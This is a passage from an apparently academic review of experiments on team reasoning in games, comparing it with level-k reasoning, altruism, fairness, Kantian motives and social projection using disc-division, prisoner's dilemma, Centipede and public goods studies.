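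The same people made very different choices in different games. In the nine games where the theories disagreed, the third option's share ranged from 1.6 to 88.9 percent, so most participants must have followed one theory's prediction in some games and the other's in the rest. Individuals differed in how often they chose the third option, but Faillo and colleagues found no clear division into team reasoners and level-k players. At most, a group of under 10 percent may have used team reasoning consistently.

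Colman and colleagues also found a mixture of approaches in their 2014 experiments, which used larger games with three or four actions per player and no outcome that was obviously best for both. Level-1 reasoning tended to be the most common, especially in the more complicated games, and players' tendency to avoid the worst possible payoff seems to have encouraged it. Team reasoning explained some choices in both the simpler and more complicated games. Stackelberg reasoning, in which players act as if their partner can foresee their choice, was fairly common in the simpler games. Most participants considered more than one approach before choosing.

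These games are a harder test than games where one outcome is best for both players, because the experimenter has to guess how a team would weigh one player's gain against the other's loss.

### Dividing money on a table

Conflicting interests disrupt coordination less when people see the game as a division of money. In 2013, Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui showed pairs of players a grid with discs worth different amounts. Each player had a base on one side of the grid and claimed any number of discs, without knowing what the other claimed. If they both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each received the value of the discs they claimed.

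In some layouts, each disc or block of discs was closer to one player's base, while in others all the discs were in the middle. Players strongly favoured the discs on their own side, although the rules gave them no right to those discs. This helped them coordinate even when one side held £6 and the other £5, though it helped less than when both sides held £5. Unlike the labels X and Y, the layout may have suggested that certain discs belonged to certain players.

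A later experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Jiwei Zheng tried to separate the effects of two features of these unequal games, the difference in earnings and the players' opposite preferences. The opposite preferences accounted for most of the drop in coordination. Unequal earnings are less of an obstacle when both players want the same outcome.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, report a companion experiment that used the same 24 layouts but a different rule, with 100 other participants at the University of East Anglia. If both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc and kept the others they had claimed. A disc that neither player claimed was also lost. Here are the payoffs with one disc worth £6 and another worth £5.

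| Two discs | Claim nothing | Claim the £5 | Claim the £6 | Claim both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 11 |
| Claim the £5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Claim the £6 | 6, 0 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Claim both | 11, 0 | 6, 0 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |

Claiming an extra disc never reduces a player's own earnings. The player gets its value if the partner hasn't claimed it and nothing for it otherwise, so claiming both discs is a dominant strategy. But if both players do this, they both get nothing. The pair does best if one player claims the £6 disc and the other claims the £5 disc.

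This rule removes a difficulty in the games with three 10s and a 9, where level-k predictions depend on how players describe their options. Claiming everything is the best reply at every level above 0, whatever a level-0 player does and however the others mentally divide up the table. The only exception is a player who is certain that the partner will claim a particular disc, and so has nothing to gain or lose by claiming it too.

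Between 35 and 63 percent of participants claimed everything, depending on the layout, and more than half did so in only four of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed half or as close to half as possible, such as £5 out of £10, or £5 or £6 out of £11. In games with four or eight discs, between 12 and 32 percent claimed some other amount, and about three quarters of those claims were for more than a fair share but less than everything.

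When the £6 and £5 discs were in the middle of the table, 31 people claimed only the £5, 19 claimed only the £6, and almost all the rest claimed both. Against a partner drawn at random from these participants, claiming both would have earned the most, about £2.81 on average, compared with about £1.86 for claiming only the £6 and about £0.95 for claiming only the £5.

A difference of £1 between the discs had little effect on how many people claimed only one. When both discs were worth £5, 51 people claimed one disc and 49 claimed both, almost the same as in the £6 and £5 game. But when the discs were worth £10 and £1, 63 percent claimed both.

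The layout affected which discs people claimed. With one £5 disc on each side, 51 people again claimed a single disc, and the results that Isoni and colleagues report imply that about 85 percent of them chose the nearer one. Two people who each claimed a single disc therefore had about a 75 percent chance of claiming different ones, compared with 50 percent when both discs were in the middle. In the unequal games with a spatial cue, 68 percent of the disadvantaged player's near-equal claims were for the smaller share, as Schelling would have expected.

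Despite these players' restraint, people in every game could expect to collect less than half of the available money, because so many of their partners claimed everything. The spatial cues raised average earnings by only about £0.20 per player.

Individuals were more consistent here than in Faillo and colleagues' experiment. Forty-one people claimed everything in more than half of their games, and 28 of them never made a near-equal claim. Another 45 made near-equal claims in more than half of their games, and 18 of them never claimed everything. Clearer types may have appeared because the disc games all pose much the same choice between restraint and taking everything, whereas the circle games differ in what makes the group-optimal option attractive.

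Some of the restraint could have been a mistake. Players may have wrongly feared that claiming too many discs would spoil the whole deal, as it would have done under the 2013 rule. Isoni and colleagues conclude that participants understood dominance, because players claimed nothing in only five of 2,400 decisions, but this shows only that people knew they had to claim something to earn something.

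### Could altruism or fairness explain the restraint?

A player who wants the pair to earn as much as possible, and is sure that the partner will claim every disc, should claim nothing, because any disc the player claims is lost to both of them. Almost nobody did this, so few people can have had both this goal and this expectation. This applies to team reasoners as well as altruists, if the team's goal is the highest total.

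A player who is less certain might behave differently. Suppose the partner claims a disc with probability *r*, and the player gives weight *w* to the partner's earnings and 1 − *w* to their own. Claiming the disc earns the player its value with probability 1 − *r* and takes that value from the partner with probability *r*. The player should therefore claim the disc if (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*) > *rw*, which simplifies to *r* + *w* < 1.

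In the game with a £5 disc on each side, about 92 percent of people claimed the disc nearer themselves, and about 57 percent claimed the disc nearer their partner. An altruist who predicted this correctly would expect their partner to claim the altruist's nearer disc with probability 0.57 and the farther one with probability 0.92. Anyone with a *w* between 0.08 and 0.43 should then claim only the nearer disc. Ordinary altruism, without team reasoning, could therefore produce the restraint in this game.

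Altruism doesn't explain the choices people made when the discs were in the middle. The partner claims each £5 disc with a probability of about 0.75, so an altruist should treat the two discs the same way, claiming both if *w* is below about 0.25 and neither if it is higher. Yet 51 people claimed exactly one disc, and nobody left both. The results suggest that people who took one disc were about equally likely to take either, which counts against the possibility that they were altruists with a hunch about which disc the partner would take. This is the better evidence against altruism, because people held back just as often when the layout didn't help them predict their partner's choice.

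A dislike of unequal earnings also fails to explain why players claim only one disc, if they predict their partners correctly. In the same game, claiming one disc earns £1.28 on average and claiming both earns £2.55. Someone who claims one disc ends up £5 behind 49 percent of the time, while someone who claims both ends up £5 ahead 51 percent of the time. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, so the small reduction in inequality can't make up for halving their earnings. A player who wrongly expected nearly everyone to claim one disc might still do the same to avoid unequal earnings, at least when the spatial cue made it easy to claim different discs.

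Players who knowingly accept the smaller share are particularly hard to explain by inequality aversion. If the discs are worth £10 and £1, and a player expects the partner to claim only the £10, claiming just the £1 would leave the player £9 behind. Claiming both would still earn the player £1 but leave them £1 ahead, because the partner would get nothing. Anyone who dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead should therefore claim both. Isoni and colleagues argue that a team reasoner can accept the £1 because this lets the pair collect all the money.

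A simpler explanation, based on fairness, doesn't depend on predicting the partner. People may follow a rule of taking no more than their share. This rule would lead them to take one of two £5 discs wherever the discs were. It would give less guidance when the discs were worth £10 and £1, and more people did claim everything in that case. A team reasoner could arrive at the same rule by asking what was best for the pair, but someone could also follow it out of good manners.

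## How can a concern for the group be told apart from altruism, fairness and efficiency?

A player who cares about their partner often chooses the same action as one who asks what is best for the pair. In Game 1 of Colman and colleagues' experiment, if a player expects their partner to choose C, choosing C pays both of them £8, while choosing D pays the player £9 and the partner £5. If the player values each pound for the partner at *v* times a pound for themselves, C is worth 8 + 8*v* and D is worth 9 + 5*v*, so C is better whenever *v* exceeds one third.

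A player can also choose C for other reasons, without thinking of the pair as a team. D would earn the player £1 more but put them £4 ahead of the other player, so anyone who would give up more than 25 pence to avoid each pound of lead will avoid D. A player who likes efficiency, meaning a high total payoff, may choose C because it brings the pair £16 instead of £14.

Games like Hi-Lo exclude all three motives because both players always get the same amount, but doing one's part for the group costs no money in these games. Someone who chooses Hi might still take the £9 in Game 1. To find out what people do when the group's gain costs them money, experimenters need games in which the players' interests conflict, but in those games altruism, fairness or efficiency could again explain people's choices.

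### When one person decides alone

An experimenter can use a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide the money. The other person has no choice to make, so the allocator's expectations are irrelevant. Someone who had played Game 1 could then choose between £8 each and £9 for themselves with £5 for the other person. If they take the £9 but chose C in Game 1 while expecting their partner to choose C, a fixed concern for the partner's earnings can't explain their choice in Game 1.

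Many people will give up some of their own payoff to increase efficiency. In 2002, Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin offered people a choice between 400 units for each player and an option that gave the chooser 375 and the other player 750. About half chose the second option, although it left them with half as much as the other player. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially those of whoever has least, than about reducing differences. They also found that people become less willing to make sacrifices for someone who has been unwilling to make them.

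Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reached a similar conclusion in 2004, after asking participants to choose among three ways of dividing money among three people. Self-interest, a preference for efficiency (a higher total payoff) and concern for the worst-off person together explained most of the choices, while the leading theories of inequality aversion failed to account for important patterns. The preference for efficiency may be less common in other groups, because the participants were students of economics and business, and Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt reported in 2006 that such students care more about efficiency than other people do.

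A concern for efficiency is hard to tell apart from team reasoning because the simplest goal a team could have is also to maximize the total payoff. A person who would pay to raise the total when deciding alone how to divide money already has a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even without team reasoning.

Allocation choices also work as a control only if people's preferences stay the same from one task to the next. James Andreoni and John Miller found that most people chose consistently across several allocation tasks with different costs of giving. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) measured how much each participant disliked earning more or less than others, then tested whether this predicted the same person's choices in other games, including a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Inequality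 aversion predicted the overall pattern of choices but predicted individuals' choices less well.

A mismatch between the two tasks is weak evidence of team reasoning. Someone who takes the £9 as an allocator but gives it up in Game 1 may be repaying the kindness they expect from their partner, or may be inconsistent. Team reasoning is also possible when the choices match, because people can think about "us" even when they alone decide how to divide the money.

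### The same trade-off in two situations

Another approach is to change the payoffs until the motives lead to different choices. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 games for points worth 17 cents each. Six of the games were sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Participants stated what they would do as the first player, how they would respond to each possible first move, and what they expected others to do.

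In two of these games, a responding player who cooperates gives up 5 points and the partner gains 55, but the circumstances of the choice differ.

| First player's move | If the responder cooperates (responder, partner) | If the responder defects (responder, partner) | Responders who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 75, 75 | 80, 20 | 50% |
| Defected | 20, 80 | 25, 25 | 13% |

A player who gives a fixed weight to the partner's payoff, or to the total, should make the same choice in both cases, but at least 37 percent of participants made different choices.

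The difference is also evidence against team reasoning that aims for the highest total, as in Bacharach's version. The pair gets 100 points if the responder cooperates after a defection and 50 otherwise, so a team reasoner with this goal should cooperate. Cooperating after a defection would have raised the pair's total in all six games, but on average only 6 percent of participants did it.

Sugden's version fits better, because a partner who has already defected gives the player no assurance of cooperation. But a dislike of unequal payoffs also fits, since cooperating makes the payoffs equal if the partner has cooperated and very unequal if the partner has defected, and so does reciprocity. The comparison makes simple altruism and a simple taste for efficiency unlikely explanations for many of these people's choices, but it doesn't show which of the remaining motives they had.

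### What if everybody did the same?

Some economists have proposed a Kantian motive, which looks even more like a concern for the group. A person with this motive prefers the action that would bring the best result if everybody took it. The name comes from Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, although Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, acknowledges that the connection is loose. A Kantian compares the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, and so cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and chooses Hi in Hi-Lo.

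A team reasoner would do the same in both games but would consider every combination of actions, including those in which the players choose different actions. This matters in a game that Istrate uses as an example.

| Better to differ | C | S |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10, 10 | 100, 200 |
| S | 200, 100 | 6, 6 |

A Kantian who has to pick one action chooses C, because the players get 10 each if both choose C and only 6 each if both choose the other action. A team reasoner sees that the pair would do far better if the two players chose different actions, though they would still need some way to decide who does what. A Kantian who can randomize does best by choosing each action about half the time, which gives each player about 79 on average if both do it. A shared coin toss that assigned one action to each player would give them an average of 150 each.

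Team reasoners and pure Kantians also respond differently to expectations. A team reasoner in Hi-Lo who knows that the partner will choose Lo also chooses Lo, because matching on Lo is then the best outcome the pair can reach. A pure Kantian chooses Hi anyway, and both players get nothing. A Kantian also doesn't need to identify with a group.

Allocation tasks can't separate a Kantian concern from a preference for efficiency when each person is equally likely to be the allocator. If both people followed the same rule, each could expect the average of the two payoffs, so a Kantian would choose the division with the highest total.

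Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore use games in which a Kantian player cares about outcomes they don't expect to occur. In one of their trust games, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player with the decision. The second player can then share the points equally or keep 90 and leave the first player 10. A player might choose to share in the second role but be certain that their partner would not.

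A first mover who expects the partner to keep the points should ignore the size of the shared payoff if they care only about how the points will actually be divided. A Kantian should respond to it, because a Kantian also imagines both players trusting and sharing. Let *κ* be the weight on this imagined outcome and 1 − *κ* the weight on the player's own actual payoff. Trusting loses the player 20 points, but only in the half of cases in which they move first, so the average loss is 10. If both players trusted and shared, each would get the shared payoff *R* instead of 30. Leaving aside any dislike of falling behind, the player should trust if *κ*(*R* − 30) exceeds 10(1 − *κ*). The weight must be above one third when *R* is 50, but only above one fifth when *R* is 70. A player with a weight of one quarter would therefore start trusting as *R* rose from 50 to 70, while still expecting the partner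 to keep the points.

The test depends on knowing what players expect, because a selfish player who thought the partner might share would also become more trusting as the shared payoff rose. The experimenters therefore asked participants about their expectations.

### Estimating the motives

With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each motive. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020) compared six utility functions, including some based on social preferences or reciprocity and one based on a Kantian concern. Each participant chose a first move, chose a response to each possible first move, and stated what they expected other responders to do.

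This game has only eight possible strategies, so a flexible model could fit almost everyone by allowing almost every strategy. The researchers used a method devised by Reinhard Selten and Wilhelm Krischker, which raises a model's score for the choices it predicts correctly and lowers it for the share of possible choices it allows. In the 2017 working paper, they reported clear differences between the models even after accounting for the number of adjustable parameters. But each person played only one game, which is too little to show how one person combines several motives.

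Van Leeuwen and Alger had each participant play 18 games. In their main model, a player puts weight *κ* on the Kantian result and 1 − *κ* on their own expected payoff, then loses satisfaction for each point they are ahead or behind. The main results exclude 24 participants with implausibly large estimates. Among the other 112, the median Kantian weight was 0.10. The median loss was 0.18 units of satisfaction per point ahead and 0.11 per point behind.

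They also sorted participants into types. With two types, 62 percent disliked both being ahead and being behind, while 38 percent disliked only being behind. With three types, 48 percent disliked both, 17 percent disliked mainly being ahead, and 36 percent disliked only being behind. Every type had a Kantian weight between 0.09 and 0.15.

A weight of 0.10 is small. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player always earns 1 more by defecting, and mutual cooperation gives each player 1 more than mutual defection. A player with no other moral or social motive would therefore cooperate only with a Kantian weight above one half. A weight of 0.10 could be enough to make someone cooperate if they already disliked earning more than the other player, but it would rarely produce cooperation by itself.

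The Kantian concern plays a smaller role in the results for individuals than in the results for types. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices. Some of these models also let attitudes to inequality change after a kind or unkind move by the partner. For each person, the researchers picked the best model using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The table shows how many of the 112 people had each motive in their best model. A person can appear in several rows.

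| Motive in the best model | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to being ahead | 77 | 69% |
| Change after a kind move | 45 | 40% |
| Attitude to being behind | 28 | 25% |
| Kantian concern | 21 | 19% |
| Change after an unkind move | 16 | 14% |
| Self-interest only | 21 | 19% |

A Kantian concern without any other motive was the best model for only five people. Eighteen games may be too few to detect a small weight in one person, so the concern could be more widespread than it appears. But it added little accuracy when the researchers predicted a person's choice in one game from the other 17. Self-interest predicted 48.8 percent of choices correctly, and including attitudes to inequality raised this to 55.2 percent. Adding a Kantian concern brought it to 55.5 percent, while adding reciprocity instead brought it to 59.1 percent.

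These estimates depend on whether the models allow for risk aversion. Allowing for it doubled the average participant's Kantian weight to 0.20, and the Kantian models then predicted new choices substantially better than the others when the researchers assumed only one or two types. About 40 percent of people also now appeared to enjoy being ahead. The label of one type changed between versions of the paper, with the 2021 draft describing it as combining a Kantian concern with spite rather than with a dislike of being behind.

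The experiment may also have encouraged people to think about both players, because everyone knew they were equally likely to end up in either role. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite evidence that this kind of uncertainty makes people choose higher total payoffs. None of their models includes team reasoning, so a team reasoner's choices would show up as a Kantian concern, a dislike of being ahead, or reciprocity. The estimates show how well these motives can describe behaviour, but they can't rule out team reasoning.

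### Six theories of the Centipede game

In *Reasons for cooperating in repeated interactions*, Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2017) varied the payoffs in the Centipede game to test six explanations of cooperation. Two players take turns to choose STOP, which ends the game, or GO, which passes the decision to the other. In one version, if the first player stops immediately, that player gets 8 units and the other gets 6. Every GO takes 2 units from the player who chooses it and gives the other player 5, so the pair gains 3.

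Standard theory predicts that the first player will stop immediately. The player with the last decision does better by stopping, so the player before them should stop first, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. In experiments, few people stop immediately.

The researchers assigned 186 people at the University of Leicester to one of four versions. The table shows how much each GO added to the pair's total, how the gap between the players' payoffs changed, and the average decision point at which the game ended.

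| Version | Added to the total by each GO | Gap between the players | Average end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant total | 0 | Grows | 2.8 |
| Growing gap | 6 | Grows | 4.5 |
| Constant gap | 10 | Stays the same | 4.0 |
| Shrinking gap | 15 | Shrinks | 5.8 |

One theory is that people keep going to beat their partner by more later. People with this motive should stop early when the gap is shrinking, but players kept going longest in that version. Two other theories are that people hope their partner will return the favour, or that they prefer doing something to ending the game. To test these, 24 people played the constant-gap version by choosing their stopping points simultaneously, so they could not return favours or take further turns. Their games ended at 3.5 on average, compared with 3.4 for 24 people who took turns. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the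 result supports neither theory.

Pulford and colleagues found that people cared about equality. But cooperation usually makes payoffs less equal in Centipede games, so the researchers rejected concern for equality as a general explanation for cooperation. The two remaining theories were that people want the highest joint payoff, or that they simplify the game to a choice between a small sure amount and a chance of more. Both theories predict less cooperation when the total payoff is constant, and cooperation did fall in that case.

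Their case for a taste for equality is weaker than it looks. They saw no other likely reason why people cooperated most when the payoff gap was shrinking, but the total payoff also grew fastest in that version. The end points match how fast the total grew, except for the difference between the growing-gap and constant-gap versions, which was not significant.

The joint payoff can't have been the only thing that mattered, though. Someone who cared about nothing else would never stop while the total was growing, yet participants stopped about nine of their 20 games on average, so roughly nine games in ten ended when a player stopped. People who scored as more cooperative on a questionnaire about social motives didn't stop significantly less often. This result doesn't support the idea that a stable personal taste for joint payoffs explains the behavior, but the evidence is weak because the groups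 were small.

Self-interest could also explain some of the early cooperation. In the version that starts with 8 and 6, the first player gets 8 by stopping. Choosing GO gets them 6 if the partner stops at once, but if the partner continues, they can get 11 by stopping on their next turn. GO therefore gives them more on average if the partner is more than 40 percent likely to continue. Even if people did want a high total, this experiment couldn't show whether they wanted it as individuals or were reasoning as a team.

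The Centipede game is also only loosely one-shot. Everyone played 20 rounds and saw the results. Players who kept the same partner cooperated slightly longer, with an average end point of 4.6 compared with 3.9 for those who got a new partner each round. Even with a new partner, players who take turns can respond to each other within a game. The simultaneous version with changing partners comes closest to a one-shot game, but its players could still learn from earlier rounds, and cooperation declined as they learned.

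### Which goal, and when?

All these designs compare people's choices with what a team would do. Karpus and Gold warn that the designs therefore also test the experimenter's assumptions about when people think as a team and what the team wants. They illustrate the problem with a game from Colman and colleagues' 2014 experiments.

| Which outcome is best? | Column player picks A | Column player picks B | Column player picks C |
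|---|---|---|---|
| Row player picks A | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row player picks B | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Row player picks C | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 5 |

Colman and colleagues assumed that a team would want the highest total, which is 7 when both players choose C. This outcome gives the row player only 1 more than the 1 that each player can guarantee themselves, and the column player 4 more. If both choose A, each gets 2 more than that guarantee, which is better by the standard of mutual advantage. Both choosing A is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, so a player who chooses A could be following standard theory or reasoning as part of a team that wants both members to benefit.

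The conclusion drawn from an experiment can also depend on which goal a team is assumed to have. In an 11-game study from 2013, Faillo and co-authors assumed that a team would aim for the outcome on which players could be sure to coordinate. This assumption correctly predicted the most common choice in seven games. Karpus and Gold suggest instead that a team first finds the outcomes with the greatest mutual benefit and then looks for one among them that stands out. If two identical options are worth 10 to each player and a third is worth 9 to each, the team would rule out the third and have to guess between the other two, as most participants seem to have done. This goal fits ten of the 11 games, but Karpus and Gold proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new games.

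Predicting when people will think as a team is also hard. Bacharach suggested that they are more likely to do so when an equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome, and less likely when one player could gain by double-crossing the other. The prisoner's dilemma has both features, so the theory is consistent with both cooperation and defection unless it specifies how strong each effect is.

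Daniel Zizzo and Jonathan Tan proposed a condition that is easier to measure, the extent to which the players' payoffs rise and fall together, and found that it predicted cooperation in some two-by-two games. It predicted choices poorly in the 2013 study. When the options were worth 10, 10 and 9 to each player, their interests were perfectly aligned, but only 18 percent chose the option worth 9. When two options paid 9 to one player and 12 to the other, and the third paid 10 and 11, their interests conflicted, yet 73 percent chose the third.

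An experimenter can avoid the dispute about goals by using games in which every proposed standard selects the same outcome as best for the pair. Karpus and Gold note that the five abstract games from 2008, including Game 1, meet this condition. But such an outcome, with its high total and equal payoffs, is also the one most likely to appeal to an altruist, a person who dislikes inequality, or someone who values efficiency.

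## What do players' expectations and stated reasons show?

Players may make the same choice with different expectations of their partner and for different reasons, so some researchers ask players what they expect, change what they know about the other player, or read their explanations. The two main theories of team reasoning differ on expectations. In Bacharach's theory, players may act for the group even when they are unsure whether the others will, while in Sugden's they first need some assurance of this.

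### How sure does a team reasoner have to be?

In Bacharach's model, a player sees a game either as a problem for "me" or as a problem for "us". Karpus and Gold compare this to the drawing that looks like a goblet or two faces, but never both at once. Each player independently identifies with the group, meaning they see the game as a problem for "us", with probability ω. The model assumes that players who identify know ω, because Bacharach thought that seeing a game this way gives a person some sense of how likely others are to do the same. Players who identify look for the rule that would give the group the highest expected payoff if everyone who identified followed it. Players who don't identify make the individually optimal choice.

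Here is a prisoner's dilemma in which being exploited is costly.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

The pair earns 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. Suppose that players who identify cooperate and the others defect. Both then cooperate with probability ω², only one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². The pair's expected total is

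8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

If players who identify with the group also defect, the total is always 6. Cooperating is the better rule only if 4ω² is greater than 2ω, so ω must be greater than one half. A rule under which only one of the two players is to cooperate would give 6 − ω, which is never the best available total.

| Chance of identifying (ω) | Pair's expected total | Expected payoff of a player who identifies | Expected payoff of a player who doesn't |
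|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 6.24 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 6.75 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.00 | 8.00 | 4.0 | – |

When ω is between 0.5 and 0.75, cooperating raises the pair's total, but cooperators earn less on average than the 3 they would get if everyone defected. The gain goes to players who don't identify with the group. Gold notes that Bacharach wanted to explain this kind of result, since some people in experiments do cooperate and get exploited.

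Sugden argues that team reasoning should not leave a person worse off. In his account, players need assurance, which is a reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its goal and will reason in the same way. According to Gold, this assurance could come from a public commitment or from long experience of how people in a population behave. Players in most one-shot experiments are anonymous strangers who can't make commitments to each other, so their assurance could come only from experience.

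The model also distinguishes team reasoners from individuals who want the highest total. Suppose each player has a chance ω of being one of these individuals and is otherwise selfish. If these individuals expect each other to cooperate, cooperating gives an expected total of 5 + 3ω and defecting gives 6 − ω, so cooperating is better when ω is above one quarter. If they expect each other to defect, defecting gives 6 and cooperating gives 5, whatever the value of ω. Above one quarter, they could therefore settle into either pattern, as in a Stag Hunt. Team reasoners compare the two patterns directly and choose cooperation only when ω is above one half.

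David Butler tested predictions of this kind in 2012. One experiment used 25 two-by-two games, including prisoner's dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm if the other gives way but both do badly if neither gives way. A second used 20 prisoner's dilemmas and 20 games of Chicken. Butler extended Bacharach's model with assumptions about types of player and their beliefs, and reported strong support for the extended version. The choices were consistent with team reasoning in general, but they didn't support Bacharach's original formula, because the values of ω that Butler calculated for each game by adding up the players' payoffs didn't predict how many people would make the team-reasoning choice.

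In a simple form of the model, ω is the same in every game, so nobody should cooperate in a game whose threshold is above ω, and a fraction ω should cooperate in every other game. In the experiments described earlier, cooperation rates change more gradually than that as the payoffs change. This could be because people disagree about how likely others are to identify, or because the payoffs affect identification itself. But experimenters can't observe ω, so a model that allowed a new value for each game could fit almost any cooperation rate.

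### Giving when others give

In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr studied how people respond to others' cooperation without having to know what those people expected others to do. In the experiment, 44 students played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member. The students first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table of the kind described earlier, entering how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. The experimenters used the table for one randomly chosen member of each group and the ordinary contribution for the rest, so either decision could affect the payment.

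Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who typically gave somewhat less than the others' average. About 30 percent gave nothing in any row of the table. Another 14 percent gave more as the others' average rose to around half of their tokens, then gave less as it rose further. In 2010, Fischbacher and Gächter reported similar figures for 140 people, with 55 percent conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. A 2018 review by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern across later studies, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

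Several of the motives discussed so far do not easily explain this result. A token in the pot costs the giver 1 and pays the group 1.6 in total, however much the others give. Anyone who wanted the group to have as much as possible, whether from altruism, a preference for efficiency or team reasoning of Bacharach's kind, should give all 20 tokens in every row, but hardly anyone did.

Sugden's requirement of assurance explains why people give nothing when the others give nothing, but it explains the middle of the table less well. The group does best when everyone gives 20. If the others give 10 each, they aren't doing their part in that plan, so it is unclear why a team reasoner would respond by giving 8 or 9. Perhaps players accept a more modest joint plan when the best one is out of reach. Reciprocity and a dislike of earning less than others explain partial matching more directly. Some of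 the matching may not be social, since many people also match the contributions of computers.

### Expecting others to do the same

Players in an ordinary one-shot game tend to expect others to choose as they do. In Colman and colleagues' abstract games, for example, most people who chose the best action for the pair expected their partner to choose it too. Team reasoning can explain this, because a player who has worked out what "we" should do will expect another team reasoner to reach the same answer. But people may also infer others' choices from their own, which psychologists call social projection.

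In a commentary on those experiments, Krueger argued that projection could explain cooperation without either social preferences or team reasoning. In this account, people try to earn as much as they can for themselves, but treat their own choice as evidence about what the other person will choose. Suppose a player in the dilemma above thinks the partner will make the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 4*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 2*p*. A selfish player who reasons this way will cooperate if *p* is above five sixths.

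Projection can also explain why players choose Hi in Hi-Lo, where Hi is worth 2*p* and Lo is worth *p*. In Game 1 of Colman and colleagues' experiment, a player who was sure of being matched would compare £8 for C, £7 for D and £6 for E, and choose C. Projection can therefore explain many of the choices that team reasoning explains. In *Social projection and person perception in experimental games*, Krueger reviewed experiments and reported that people who project more strongly are more likely to cooperate. In *Evidential equilibria*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013) say that people often treat their own actions as evidence about others in one-shot games, and list voting and public goods among the cases that are hard to explain with standard theory.

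This reasoning is weak because the player's choice doesn't affect the partner's. If people are alike, a person's first inclination may be good evidence about a stranger. But once the player has noticed that inclination, switching to defection earns the player more without making the stranger any less likely to cooperate. Krueger's theory, however, is a claim about how people think, so it could be true even if the reasoning is faulty.

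One test of projection is to tell people what the other player has chosen. Their own choice is then no longer evidence of the other player's, so projection should stop producing cooperation. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did this in 1992 with 80 Princeton students, who played a series of one-shot games on a computer, each against what they believed was a different person. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, while a lone defector got 85 and a lone cooperator 25.

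| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the other player's choice | 37% |

People who care only about outcomes, and who would defect whether the other player cooperated or defected, should also defect when they don't know the other player's choice. Players cooperated in at least one of the two known cases no more than 19 percent of the time (3 plus 16), yet they cooperated 37 percent of the time when they didn't know. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the same person defected in both known cases and cooperated in the unknown one. This counts against altruism, inequality aversion and a taste for efficiency as explanations of the extra cooperation. It also counts against reciprocity, since people should be most willing to return a kindness when they know they have received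 one.

Krueger's theory predicts this result. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people may act as if their choice could influence the other player's, even though they know that it can't. They also gave an explanation close to team reasoning. Once a player knows the other's choice, only their own decision is left to settle the outcome. A player who doesn't know it faces all four possible outcomes, which depend on both players, and may find it more natural to ask which is best for the pair. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both predict that cooperation will fall once the player learns the other's choice.

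Sugden's version of team reasoning fits the evidence less well. Players cooperated less when they knew that the other player had cooperated than when they did not know the other's choice, even though this knowledge is the best possible assurance.

Other experiments have found far more cooperation among players who knew that the other player had cooperated. In one of Van Leeuwen and Alger's sequential dilemmas, half of the responders cooperated after the first player had done so. The conditional cooperators in public goods games also respond to contributions that they treat as settled. The way players learned about the other's choice may explain the difference. In a sequential game, the first player takes a risk knowing that the second will see it, and the second may want to honour that trust. Shafir and Tversky's players saw a choice that the other person had made without expecting it to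 be seen. The experimenters presented this information as a bonus, so players may have felt that they were supposed to take advantage of it.

Projection can't explain cooperation by people who already know the other player's choice, so it can't be the only cause of cooperation. It remains a serious alternative explanation when players choose at the same time, as they do in most of the experiments that researchers cite as evidence of team reasoning.

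### The reply to Krueger

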